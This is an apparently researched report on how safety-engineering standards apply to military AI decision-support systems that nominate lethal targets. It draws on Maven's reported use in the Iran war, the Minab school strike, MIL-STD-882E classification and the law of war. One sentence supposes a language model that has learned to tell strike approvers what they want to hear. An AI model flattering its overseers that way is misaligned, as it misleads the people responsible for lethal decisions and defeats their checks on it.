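# Safety engineering for military AI decision-support systems used in lethal targeting

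## How AI decision-support systems are used to choose targets

An AI decision-support system is software that uses artificial intelligence to analyse data and make recommendations to a human decision-maker. Armed forces use such software for supply, maintenance and war games, and in recent years they have also used it for targeting, which means choosing what or whom to attack. In targeting, the software mainly produces nominations, which are recommendations to treat a person or object as a target. Human analysts also make nominations, as they did long before the software existed. An approver, usually a commander or an officer acting for one, accepts or rejects each nomination before a strike.

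Aviation, nuclear power and other industries use safety engineering to show that a system is safe enough before anyone relies on it. Engineers developed its methods for systems such as airliners and reactors, which should not hurt anyone. A targeting system helps people kill on purpose, so the harm its engineers have to prevent is a mistaken strike, meaning a strike on a person or object that was not a lawful target. A mistaken strike is a mistake of fact, which may or may not be a breach of law. How far the older industries' methods apply to targeting systems depends partly on where such a mistake can start.

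### From sensor data to a strike

Military doctrines divide targeting into phases but differ on how many. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) condenses several doctrines into four phases: commanders set goals; staff identify targets, list them and choose the means of attack; forces carry out the mission; and analysts assess the result. A training guide from the US Joint Chiefs of Staff has six because it treats the analysis of capabilities and the commander's decision as separate phases. In practice, the phases overlap and lead back to earlier ones.

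The time staff have to check a target matters more than the number of phases in the targeting process. In deliberate targeting, staff know of a target early enough to include it in a plan. Dynamic targeting covers targets found too late for that, and the doctrine of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2018) lists its steps as find, fix, track, target and engage. The U.S. Air Force's *Annex 3-60 Targeting* warns against assuming that deliberate targeting is for fixed targets and dynamic targeting for mobile ones. For example, a building is a dynamic target if staff learn what it is used for only an hour before the strike, and they then have at most an hour to check that information.

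Suppose an army suspects that its enemy hides missile launchers in warehouses on the edge of a city. Satellites photograph the district and a drone films it. The US military's Maven Smart System can search such images with computer-vision models, which learn from labelled images to recognise objects. A potential target then appears inside a yellow box on the user's screen, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington. Militaries automate this search because of the volume of images. A technology chief at the satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's imagery.

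Project Maven's software was poor at detection at first. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), Katrina Manson, a reporter who wrote a history of the programme, describes an early trial in Somalia. The software classified each video frame separately, so its labels flickered on and off, and the analysts soon stopped using it. Later it detected a person hiding in bushes whom no human had spotted. The team also had to choose between marking a person with a box and covering them with a blob, which could hide a weapon on the shoulder.

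Detecting a launcher beside a warehouse only identifies an object in an image. The next step, fusion, combines the image with other intelligence, such as radar, intercepted communications, documents and earlier reports. Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, fed its copy of Maven from 179 data sources in 2024, according to a count by Manson that CSIS cites. Fusion turns a sighting of a launcher on one day into the conclusion that the enemy uses the warehouse. It can also carry forward an old error if one of the sources is an outdated map.

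Software can then nominate targets by correlation. Blanchard and Bruun give the example of a person whose daily movements resemble those of people already under suspicion. The best-known systems of this kind are Israel's Lavender and Gospel, which reportedly nominated people and buildings in Gaza. Software can also rank the targets on a list. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that Maven's users can generate lists by category, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and order them by strategic importance. The order affects which targets people review first and, on a busy day, which ones they don't review at all.

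Maven also pairs targets with weapons. It proposes aircraft or other strike assets and compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel. According to The Guardian, as relayed by The Decoder, the software also considers weapon stocks and past performance, and uses automated reasoning to evaluate the legal grounds for a strike. A former technology chief of Maven told Manson that large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can absorb thousands of detections, find patterns across time and help analysts work out possible courses of action. Users can also upload documents and ask the models about them in ordinary language. Reading a model's summary puts an approver one step further from the evidence than looking at the photograph would.

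After approval, a user can order the strike from the same screen and watch its effects through the sensors. Analysts then assess the damage, again with AI help. Klare reports that the software can turn damage reports into new target lists within minutes. A wrong assessment can therefore lead to a wrong nomination in the next round.

### Maven and the war with Iran

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon effort to use AI to analyze drone footage. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir, a data-analytics company, took over as the main industry partner and built the Maven Smart System, the platform on which users see and act on the data. Much of the computer vision comes from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, the US agency for maps and satellite imagery, which took charge of that work in January 2023. The agency claims on its page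 *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* that it has improved the models "to meet or exceed human detection, classification, and tracking performance", but the page gives no test results.

Maven is now in routine use. It had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, and CSIS extrapolates from Palantir's claimed growth to about 80,000 a year later. In a series of exercises in 2023 and 2024, an army corps using Maven matched the output of the 2003 Iraq war's targeting cell with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. That comparison measures speed and staffing, not harm to civilians. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) found no evidence that the system's first uses in Somalia reduced civilian harm.

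Claude, a language model made by the AI company Anthropic, came to classified US networks in November 2024 through a partnership with Palantir. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Central Command has said publicly that US forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and that AI tools sped up the work. It had not named the tools when Manson spoke to Hendrix in April, but Manson identified them as Maven and Claude from her own separate reporting. There has been stronger evidence of Maven's role since June, when Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, gave a sworn declaration in a court case. *Pentagon reveals Musk's Grok AI used in Iran war* (Gungor, 2026) quotes him as crediting Maven workflows with enabling strikes on 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours.

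The evidence about what Claude did is weaker. The Washington Post's report, which News' *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026) relays at length, relied on unnamed sources. Two of them said that Maven with Claude had generated hundreds of possible targets, ranked them and supplied their exact coordinates. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) quotes The Wall Street Journal, which listed Claude's uses as "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios". Neither account distinguishes what Claude did from what the rest of Maven did. For instance, the coordinates may well have come from imagery software and databases that Maven had before Claude was added.

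Stanley's declaration made this even less clear, because he also praised the efficiency made possible by a version of Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company xAI. Some headlines then credited Grok with the strikes. However, CSIS writes that Anthropic's models have powered Maven's language functions to date, and eWeek's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Helped Direct 2,000 US Strikes in Iran* notes that Stanley did not describe Grok as making battlefield decisions by itself. The Pentagon had meanwhile ordered Claude's removal in a dispute over permitted uses. It is not publicly known which model was used for which targets. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment to Al-Monitor (2026) on how Maven had performed.

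The figure of 1,000 targets a day describes only the opening day. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day, and Al-Monitor cites a CSIS estimate of 300 to 500 a day after three weeks. Officials have claimed far higher figures for the software. Hvylya, relaying an extract from Manson's book, gives 5,000 targets a day with language models. No published count of strikes in Iran comes near that. The Iran counts also cover only targets that were struck. They do not include how many targets the software nominated, how many the approvers rejected, or how long anyone looked at each.

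A strike on the first day hit a girls' school in the city of Minab. Klare reports more than 170 dead, most of them children; O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports 156 civilians killed, 120 of them children. The school had once been part of a military base, and according to Central Command's preliminary assessment, US intelligence maps did not show the change. According to Klare's account of that assessment, the site was placed on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision, but officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to be the cause. The Pentagon had still not released its findings in late November. AI's role in the strike remains unsettled, though an outdated map could have led to the same mistake whether or not AI was used.

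### Where decision support shades into autonomy

Once activated, an autonomous weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets without human intervention, so if it mistakes a civilian for a combatant, it attacks unless something stops it. Blanchard and Bruun point out that the same error by a decision-support system leads to harm only when a person believes the output and acts on it. Protection against the system's errors therefore depends on whether users can challenge, correct or disregard wrong outputs.

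The same equipment can be either kind of system, depending on a switch setting. The Patriot air-defence missile system has a manual mode, in which an operator decides whether to engage the target that the system has selected, and an automatic mode, in which it fires without the operator.

Quick approval can have a similar effect without a switch. Suppose the approver of the warehouse strike has one minute to read a summary and decide whether to press a button. The approver still formally makes the final decision, but has no time to look at the older imagery or call an analyst who knows the district, so the approval adds little to the nomination. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking, makes this worse because even an approver who has time to check may not do so.

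A commentary in War on the Rocks, a defence journal, puts approval time at roughly 86 seconds per decision by dividing 24 hours by a thousand strikes. This calculation assumes one decision at a time. Ten approvers working in parallel around the clock would have more than 14 minutes for each decision, and the opening targets of a planned campaign may have had weeks of review. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that operators' time to review a target is "exceedingly small", but he gave no measurement.

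CSIS takes the more favourable view that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", because people can check the AI's labels within the platform. But being able to check the labels does not mean that people check them carefully. Manson offers more informative evidence. Maven's developers told her that humans used to act at six points in the decision cycle, but computers were taking over at three of them and the human was becoming a supervisor at one. The commander kept the final decision to strike. Manson added that US leaders often promise a human will always be "in the loop", while Pentagon policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", which could allow mere supervision.

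### The three duties of the law of war

The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, sets the conditions any strike must meet, whatever software is involved. The main treaty text is the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified it but accepts the three basic duties, in some form, as customary law.

The principle of distinction requires the parties to a conflict to direct attacks only at combatants, civilians taking a direct part in hostilities, and military objectives. A building is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action and its destruction offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances of the time. The requirement to judge by current circumstances matters a great deal for software because a warehouse that held launchers in March may hold flour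 in April and look the same from above.

Proportionality applies even when the target is military. An attack is unlawful if the attacker expects it to cause civilian deaths, injuries or damage that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. If a warehouse holds two launchers, software can estimate how many people are in the street behind it at a given hour, but the law provides no formula for judging whether harming that many people would be excessive in relation to the advantage of destroying the launchers.

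Precautions in attack require attackers to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, to choose weapons and timing that keep civilian harm to a minimum, to call off an attack when it becomes apparent that the target is not military, and to warn civilians where circumstances permit. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, including military ones. A faster system might leave more time for verification, or an army might use the time saved to carry out more strikes.

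### Safety engineering's terms

In safety engineering, a hazard is a condition of the system, such as an outdated map, that can lead to unintended harm, such as a mistaken strike. Risk combines the severity of a harm with its likelihood, so a rare failure that kills hundreds may carry the same risk as a common one that breaks windows.

Verification checks whether a system meets its specification, and validation checks whether it does its job in the conditions of real use. A detector might pass verification by finding nine launchers in ten in clear daylight images, as its contract requires. It might then fail validation because it finds only three in ten in a smoky city where the enemy covers launchers with tarpaulins. Evidence from both goes into a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. A safety case for finding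 tanks in a desert therefore doesn't support using the system to find launchers in a city.

Blanchard and Bruun define reliability as functioning as intended for a given time in a given environment. Software that accurately passes on whatever its database contains is reliable, but it is dangerous if the database is bad.

"Safe" here has its engineering meaning, a low enough risk of unintended harm. Calling a system safe does not imply that the war is just or that a lawful strike is wise. People who work on AI often use "safety" to mean alignment, which is whether a model pursues the goals its developers intend, without deceiving them or escaping their control. The two senses can overlap, for example if a language model has learned to tell approvers what they want to hear, but they are mostly separate. An image detector that mistakes a school for a barracks has no goals to misalign, and an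 aligned language model working from an old map can still contribute to a mistaken strike.

### An invented system

Real error rates for systems in combat are mostly secret, so the working example here is an invented system with made-up numbers. It recommends 1,000 buildings a day as targets, and 50 of them are not military.

The system recommends 1,000 buildings a day and is right 95% of the time. If the approvers accept every recommendation and every strike goes ahead, there will be 50 mistaken strikes a day, or 1,500 in a 30-day month. If they catch 40 of the 50 mistakes, ten mistaken strikes a day remain, and they will probably also have rejected some of the 950 military buildings. The screen may show nothing that distinguishes the 50 mistakes, since each comes with coordinates, a rank and a summary much like the others.

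The figure of 50 includes only failures of distinction. It excludes civilians killed in strikes on the other 950 buildings, whom the rules on proportionality and precautions also protect, and military buildings that the system misses. A real army would not know this figure. It would see 1,000 nominations and would have to use tests and past strikes to estimate how many were wrong.

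## Deciding which safety standards apply and how strictly

To show that the invented system was safe enough, an engineer would first choose a standard, which sets the level of rigour, meaning how much analysis and testing the developer has to do. None of the main safety standards deals specifically with software that nominates targets. The engineer can borrow from standards for aircraft, factories and cars, or use a US military standard that covers defence systems in general. All of them require more work where a failure could do more harm, but they differ in how much they reduce that requirement when a person might catch the failure in time.

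### What civil industries require before use

Makers of airborne software follow DO-178C, which the American aviation body RTCA published in 2011. The developer assigns the software a level based on how bad its worst failure could be. Software that could bring down the aircraft is Level A and has 71 objectives to meet, while software with no effect on safety is Level E and has none. At Level A, the developer traces every requirement to the code that carries it out and the tests that check it, and shows that the tests exercised the code thoroughly. People who did not do the work must check much of it. A government authority, such as the Federal Aviation Administration in the United States, examines the evidence when it certifies the whole aircraft and does not certify the software separately.

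IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems in industry, such as a controller that shuts down a chemical plant when the pressure gets too high. Developers work out how much each safety function has to reduce the risk, then assign the function an integrity level from 1 to 4. Each level has a numerical failure target and a list of recommended techniques. An independent assessor then judges whether the function meets its level, and at level 4 the assessor should come from a separate organisation. Private companies, such as Germany's TÜV firms, issue certificates. The 2010 edition advises against using AI to correct faults at any level above 1.

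Carmakers use ISO 26262 for hazards caused by malfunctioning electronics. They rate each hazard by its severity, how often the car is in the relevant situation, and how easily the driver could avoid the harm. Together, these ratings set a level from A to D, with D the strictest.

A car's camera can also work as designed and still mistake a white lorry for bright sky. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers harm that occurs without a malfunction. Developers look for conditions that trigger wrong behaviour, such as low sun, test the ones they find, and gather evidence that the ones they haven't found are rare. Most of the invented system's errors would probably be of this kind. For example, it might nominate a school because the school looks like a barracks from above.

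Neither ISO standard is a law. In Europe a national authority approves each type of vehicle against separate regulations, and in the United States the manufacturer certifies that the car meets federal safety standards. Carmakers usually follow the ISO standards anyway and require their suppliers to do so, sometimes with an outside assessment.

The AI supplement, ISO/PAS 8800, came out in December 2024. Developers who follow it specify what the training and test data must contain, analyse where the model performs badly, argue that the remaining errors are acceptable, and keep monitoring the model after release. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) shows how a developer might apply it. An overview published by ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, lists ISO/PAS 8800 alongside ISO/IEC 5469, a more general document on AI in safety systems.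 ISO/IEC 5469 distinguishes AI that existing safety standards can handle, AI that needs extra methods, and AI for which nobody yet has adequate methods.

### Why two of the main tools fail on a trained model

Tracing requirements to code works well for software that people write line by line. Suppose a system must withhold any target nomination for a building on the no-strike list, which names places that forces may not attack. A developer can point to the lines that compare each nomination with the list, an inspector can read them, and a tester can enter a listed hospital and check that the system withholds it.

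A requirement not to nominate schools cannot be traced to a specific part of the software if a neural network does the recognising. The network's behaviour depends on millions of numbers, called weights, which training adjusted to fit labelled images. No particular weight implements the rule about schools, since the same weights also help to recognise launchers and barracks. The code that multiplies the weights by the pixels is short and easy to trace, but it would be the same if the network had learned to classify schools as barracks.

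The other tool measures how much of the code the tests exercise. Level A of DO-178C requires modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which means the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose the software releases a nomination if the building is inside the search area and either a fresh image or a human source confirms its use. These three yes-or-no conditions have eight combinations, but four well-chosen tests are enough to show this for all three.

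A neural network's code contains few branching decisions. It runs much the same multiplications on every image, so a single photograph of a warehouse may exercise almost all of the code. The developer can then report nearly full code coverage after one test without knowing how the network will classify the next warehouse.

Testing every possible input isn't an option. A greyscale image of just 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades for each pixel, has 256^10,000 possible versions, a number with about 24,000 digits. Nagy and Sivapragasam, safety researchers for the US Navy, write in *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions* (2021) that exhaustive testing is possible in theory for some designs, but the computing time makes it almost impossible even for small systems.

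This conclusion applies only to the trained model. The map database, the user interface and the code that copies coordinates between them are ordinary software, and the two older tools still work as well on them. An error in copying coordinates can also kill people, so a sensible engineer would keep both tools for the ordinary code and rely mainly on statistical testing for the model.

### Classifying the invented system under MIL-STD-882E

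The Pentagon's general safety standard is the Department of Defense's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E. A contract can make it binding. DeLuca and Vega (2024) note in *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response (CHMR)* that a department instruction also tells lead engineers to apply its method. The standard's definition of software includes commercial products, so buying a finished system doesn't avoid it. If Maven has been classified under the standard, the result is not public.

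Before using the tables, the engineer has to decide whether a mistaken strike counts as a mishap, because the Department of Defense defines a mishap as an event that results in "unintentional" death, injury or damage. An approver who mistakes a school for a barracks intends to destroy the building but not to kill children. An exercise by Nagy and Sivapragasam suggests that safety engineers would count such a strike as a mishap. In their invented mission, two robots carry hazardous packages to one person and use image recognition to pick out the recipient from similar-looking people. They rated delivery to the wrong person as a catastrophic mishap. This report classifies a mistaken strike the same way.

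The engineer first assigns each hazard to one of four severity categories. Any hazard that could kill someone is in the highest, Catastrophic. All 50 wrong nominations belong there unless the engineer can show that nobody could be inside the buildings. The scale doesn't distinguish one death from many, so a strike that kills one night watchman is in the same category as one that kills 170 people in a school.

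For hardware, the engineer would combine severity with probability. If approvers authorize ten mistaken strikes a day, the probability is Frequent and the risk is High, the top of four levels. The Department of Defense asks for a different method for software because, it argues, historical data cannot show how likely a software function is to fail. That argument is reasonable for hand-written code, which fails every time a certain input reaches a certain bug. It is less convincing for a trained model, because testers can estimate how often the model is wrong about a given kind of image.

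The standard replaces probability with the software control category, which describes how much the software controls the outcome. Severity and control category together give a criticality index, which sets the level of rigour. The table shows the result for each category when people could die.

| Software control category | What puts software in it | Does the invented system fit? | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
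| 1. Autonomous | It controls dangerous hardware and nobody can safely intervene | Only if nominations went straight to a weapon | 1 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | It controls hardware but leaves time for an independent safeguard, or it displays information on which an operator must act at once to prevent harm | Yes, if strikes went ahead unless someone objected in time | 1 |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | It supplies safety-critical information for critical decisions, and several independent safeguards cover each hazard | Yes, if there are such safeguards | 2 |
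| 4. Influential | It supplies safety-related information, and nobody has to act to avoid harm | A developer could argue so, but the definitions count against it | 3 |
| 5. No safety impact | It supplies no information that matters for safety | No | 5 |

Indexes 1, 2 and 3 all require the developer to analyse the requirements and architecture and to carry out in-depth safety testing. Index 2 also requires analysis of the design, and index 1 requires analysis of both the design and the code.

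The developer of the invented system might well ask for category 4, because the software only informs a decision and no strike takes place if the approver does nothing. However, category 4 is for "safety-related" information, and the Department of Defense reserves that term for harm no worse than a minor injury or a moderate financial loss. Information that could lead to deaths is safety-critical. The standard isn't entirely consistent, since its matrix also gives an index for category 4 software with catastrophic consequences, which a determined developer could use to argue for index 3.

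Category 3 looks like a better match, because the system supplies safety-critical information for critical decisions. But the category also requires several redundant, independent safeguards for each hazardous condition. If the condition is an outdated map, an approver who reads a summary the system wrote from that map is not an independent safeguard, and a second approver at the same screen hardly helps. A separately maintained register of schools that automatically blocks nominations would be more independent, as would an analyst who studies a new drone image without knowing the system's conclusion.

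With safeguards like these, the hypothetical system would be in category 3 and have index 2. As described so far, it has only approvers, and none of the categories fits it exactly. A cautious engineer would choose category 2 and index 1, while a developer who considered the approvers sufficient safeguards would choose category 3.

The tasks required at Index 1 include analysing the code, which reveals very little about a trained model. The army can still field the model if an authorised official accepts the risk. If the developer leaves out required tasks, the programme records the software's contribution to risk as High, and the programme manager must either pay for the missing work or prepare a formal risk assessment for that official.

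### How a human approver reduces the rigour

MIL-STD-882E demands less of software that only informs a person's decision. The model in the hypothetical system would have a software criticality index of 1, the strictest level, if it were connected directly to a weapon. The same model would have an index of 2 with an approver and independent safeguards, even though it would still make 50 errors a day. If the developer successfully argued for category 4, the index would be 3.

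There is good reason for a rule like this. A pressure controller is less dangerous in a plant that also has a mechanical relief valve, so engineers can reasonably spend less effort on the controller. Nagy and Sivapragasam recommend this approach for AI, arguing that the index 1 tasks are probably impossible to complete on a trained model. Until better analysis exists, they say, the most effective course is to give the model less control and aim for category 3. This works only if whatever takes over the control stops errors. A relief valve has a known opening pressure and a test record. An approver's ability to catch wrong nominations also needs evidence, but the control category does not depend on a measured catch rate.

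Under the same standard, people count for much less in reducing a hazard. The Department of Defense ranks measures by effectiveness, starting with designing the hazard out, then design changes that reduce it, engineered safety features and warning devices. Procedures, training, signs and protective equipment come last, and developers should avoid relying on these alone when a hazard could kill. An order telling approvers to check every nomination carefully is a procedure, so it is among the weakest protections the standard recognises, yet the approver can still help to lower the level of rigour.

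Carmakers also get credit for a human who can prevent harm, but ISO 26262 ties the credit to numbers. For a hazard with the highest severity and exposure ratings, the required level drops from D to C only if at least 90% of drivers could avoid the harm. The standard's guidance discusses tests in which 20 out of 20 drivers succeed, which supports a figure of about 85% with 95% confidence. The invented approvers catch 40 of the 50 errors, or 80%, which would not lower the level under the car standard. The comparison is loose because that standard counts drivers, not errors.

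*Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) proposes using the car standard in military projects because MIL-STD-882E offers little detail on how to mitigate a risk of a given rating. A targeting programme could likewise borrow the idea of a minimum catch rate, but it would have to choose its own figure, since a driver who brakes for an obstacle can see the danger directly and an approver often can't.

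The present rule gives developers a reason to describe their software as advisory. Nagy and Sivapragasam's table of the people with a stake in naval AI safety suggests that such a description might meet little resistance. In their table, the programme manager is under pressure to meet the military requirement and accepts the risk. The weapon's users assume that the AI is safe and don't know that the analysis is missing, and the person killed in a mishap doesn't know that the hazard exists.

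### Changes to the US standard since 2012

The version now in force is the Department of Defense's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), which adds amendments called Change 1. According to Hales (2023), in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*, the amendments were meant to bring the reduction of civilian harm into safety reviews. They define civilian harm as death or injury of civilians and damage to objects that are not military objectives, and add civilian-harm requirements to the examples of requirements a programme should identify.

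This makes it harder to argue that a mistaken strike lies outside the standard. But the plan behind the amendments focused on munitions, and its examples are features such as the ability to abort a weapon after launch or adjust the size of its explosion. Hales lists no change to the definition of a mishap or to the software tables, so an engineer would still classify the hypothetical system the same way as in 2012.

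A larger revision has been slow. A working group set up in 2021 looked for a non-government standard to replace MIL-STD-882E and found one serious candidate, which it rejected in December 2022. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, report that the group identified 62 gaps in the standard and that a new edition, 882F, would follow in stages if the department approved it. A Department of the Air Force (2026) supplement, dated 1 May, still refers to 882E with Change 1. The Department of Defense's web page *System Safety Engineering* lists the update as work in progress and names AI as one reason the discipline needs to develop.

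Guidance on AI exists mainly for unmanned vehicles. The Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) supplements MIL-STD-882E with principles for AI and autonomy. Under the guide, programmes should record an engineering reason for any departure from these principles and have the official responsible for accepting risk approve it. The guide mentions the danger of an AI system causing unintended harm to complete its mission. It covers a drone that searches for launchers but not a computer at headquarters that nominates the same launchers for crewed aircraft, although an engineer could choose to apply the principles there too.

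The three services have a handbook on software safety in general and a companion guide, the Joint Services – Software Safety Authorities' *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018). Nagy and Sivapragasam knew the handbook and the research around it, but wrote in May 2021 that no guidance existed on how to analyse the safety of AI functions.

### The British rules

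The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), also known as Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936), clearly covers decision-support systems. The ministry calls it the principal policy framework for adopting AI safely and responsibly. Its examples of what is in scope include software that recognises objects in surveillance images and AI in decision-support tools. The invented system would be covered whether or not it counted as a weapon.

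According to the law firm Burges Salmon, project teams must show that the system performs reliably within its operational design domain, which is the set of conditions it was built for, and keep monitoring it in use. The wider safety case must also cover the risks that come from AI. The firm describes further ministry guidance, the AIPH, on the evidence suppliers should provide at each stage of a system's life.

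Defence Standard 00-56, the ministry's general safety standard for contractors, requires the safety case. Unlike MIL-STD-882E, which sets tasks, it sets goals. A contractor must find the hazards, reduce the risks as far as is reasonably practicable and make a convincing case. The standard has no table that automatically lowers the requirements because a person approves each strike. A contractor who relies on the approver must argue that the approver will catch the errors, and the ministry can reject that argument. This approach suits AI better than a fixed list of tasks that may be impossible to carry out, but it depends on reviewers who know enough to recognise a weak argument and have the authority to delay the project.

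For military drones that do not need full certification, Britain's Military Aviation Authority (2025) bases the level of technical scrutiny on the risk to other people's lives, the drone's technical characteristics and its planned use. These rules cover flying the aircraft, so a drone could satisfy them and still supply images to software that nominates the wrong building as a target.

### Whether the rules on weapons and AI apply

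The Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09, last updated in January 2023. According to DeLuca and Vega, it requires rigorous verification and validation, realistic testing and attention to system safety in the design of both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Most autonomous weapons also need approval from a group of senior officials before development and again before use. Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected, are normally exempt from this senior review, even if their software finds the targets and points them out.

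Whether the directive covers a decision-support system depends largely on how the army connects it. If the invented system were part of a missile battery and the operator fired from the same console, the whole could be a semi-autonomous weapon and would need the testing. If the system sent the same 1,000 buildings to a planning staff, who passed the approved ones to pilots, the army could call it an intelligence tool and not apply the directive, even though the 50 errors would be just as dangerous. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, points out that people don't agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

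The directive may soon change. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum ordering the Pentagon to speed up its use of AI. Associated Press' *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) reports that the memorandum also requires the Pentagon to update the directive to account for AI's growing capabilities. Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement* says the Pentagon had 90 days, until 3 September, to make the update and must review the directive every year. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline or whether the new text will mention decision support.

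NSPM-11 replaces the previous administration's national security memorandum on AI (Edwards, 2026, *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive*) and requires AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". According to Mondaq, agencies must also use contract terms to ensure that no company can disable or materially modify an AI system. These terms are meant to stop a supplier from cutting off the armed forces, but they could also stop a supplier that discovers a dangerous fault from withdrawing its model without the Pentagon's agreement.

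Some members of Congress want binding limits on military AI. In *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, Wilbanks and Chappell (2026) described Senate efforts to regulate and restrict how the Pentagon develops and uses AI, and judged that they left important gaps in the protection of civilians. As of mid-July these were still proposals, so they gave engineers no requirements to design to. If such measures become law, it is usually as part of the annual defence authorisation act, which Congress tends to pass in December.

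The European Union's AI Act sets strict requirements for high-risk AI, but it exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exemption applies regardless of who builds or operates the system, so a private company that makes targeting software for an army has no duties under the Act for that product. If the company also sold the software to a police force to search drone footage for suspects, the Act would cover that civilian use, and the company might have to document its data, test its accuracy and provide for human oversight. A European army could ask for the same documents in its contract, but the Act does not require it to.

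Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. States carry out these legal reviews themselves, and no outside body checks them. The United States is not a party to the protocol but reviews the legality of its weapons under its own policy.

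Decision-support software may well be a means or method of warfare if it shapes which targets an army attacks, though it is not obviously a weapon. Assaad and Dorsey (2025) argue in *Designing Lawful Military AI* that the reviews should extend to it. But they think Israel's Lavender and Gospel could in principle pass the formal criteria, because the difficulty lies less in the systems' design than in the number of targets they produce and how armies use them. The invented system could pass too, because a reviewer could easily find a lawful use for it, such as suggesting buildings for analysts to investigate over several days, and the army could then use it to approve 1,000 strikes a day.

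Assaad and Dorsey also object to doing the review only once. A supplier can retrain a model after the lawyers have approved it, and users can find new purposes for software that has not changed. Assaad and Dorsey think a change like Maven's move from video analysis to targeting needs a new review, because the original approval was for a different use.

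## Identifying hazards when the system helps to kill

After choosing a standard, a safety engineer lists the hazards. Every later step depends on this list, because nobody tests for a hazard that isn't on it. With most machines, the engineer can assume the machine should never hurt anyone. MIL-STD-882E defines safety as freedom from conditions that can cause death or injury. No working missile could meet that definition, so in practice the engineer relies on a narrower term, "mishap".

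### When a planned strike is an accident

The Department of Defense limits the term "mishap" to an "event or series of events resulting in unintentional death, injury", illness or damage, which separates accidents from a weapon's normal use. It is a mishap if a bomb falls off a wing on the runway and kills a mechanic, but not if a pilot drops the same bomb on a barracks and kills a soldier.

A strike on a school that the target list describes as a barracks is harder to classify. The approver meant to destroy that building and kill the people inside, and the bomb did both. The drone's camera worked, the software retrieved the database entry correctly, and the pilot hit the right coordinates. The only mistake was about who the people inside were, and the definition doesn't make clear whether that makes their deaths unintentional. The department's definition of a hazard is also hard to apply,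 because it refers to a condition that could lead to an "unplanned event" and staff had planned this strike in detail.

The Department of Defense's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, includes negative environmental impacts from planned events in its definition of a mishap, so a scheduled weapons test that pollutes a river counts as one. The definition has no similar provision for people killed in a planned strike.

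Friendly fire is a closer precedent. A gunner who mistakes an allied vehicle for an enemy one also means to destroy it, and is wrong only about who is inside. *DoDI 6055.07* (2011), a Department of Defense instruction on investigating and reporting mishaps, has an enclosure on friendly fire. This suggests that an accident system can cover deliberate fire at the wrong people, which supports counting a mistaken strike as a mishap. It doesn't prove that the department would treat a mistaken strike on civilians the same way.

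The instruction's own definition of a mishap, which the Air Force quotes in a list of safety terms, includes injuries that the department's activities cause to people outside it. But the event again has to be unplanned, and military accident reports usually exclude combat losses. An engineer who searched those reports to learn how often mistaken strikes happen might find very few.

### Whose safety counts

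The Department of Defense's *Standard Practice for System Safety* (2000), the predecessor of MIL-STD-882E, began with a commitment to protect "private and public personnel" from accidental death. In 2012 the department shortened this to "personnel", though it still told engineers to consider effects on "the public" when looking for hazards. On its website, the department promises systems that are "safe for Warfighters and for the public". None of these passages makes clear whether the public includes the residents of an enemy city.

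The 2023 amendments come closer to an answer. Hales reports that the foreword now mentions "mitigating risk of civilian harm" alongside the protection of personnel. The definition of civilian harm omits the word "unintentional", so it covers a family killed by a strike on the launcher next door as well as one killed by a mistaken strike. It also extends, as far as practicable, to the infrastructure and essential services on which civilians depend. DeLuca and Vega add displacement and loss of livelihood to the effects that engineers should understand.

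An engineer on a US programme therefore has good reason to list harm to enemy civilians. A contractor who wanted a shorter list could still argue that bystanders' deaths in a planned strike are not mishaps and are a matter for commanders and lawyers.

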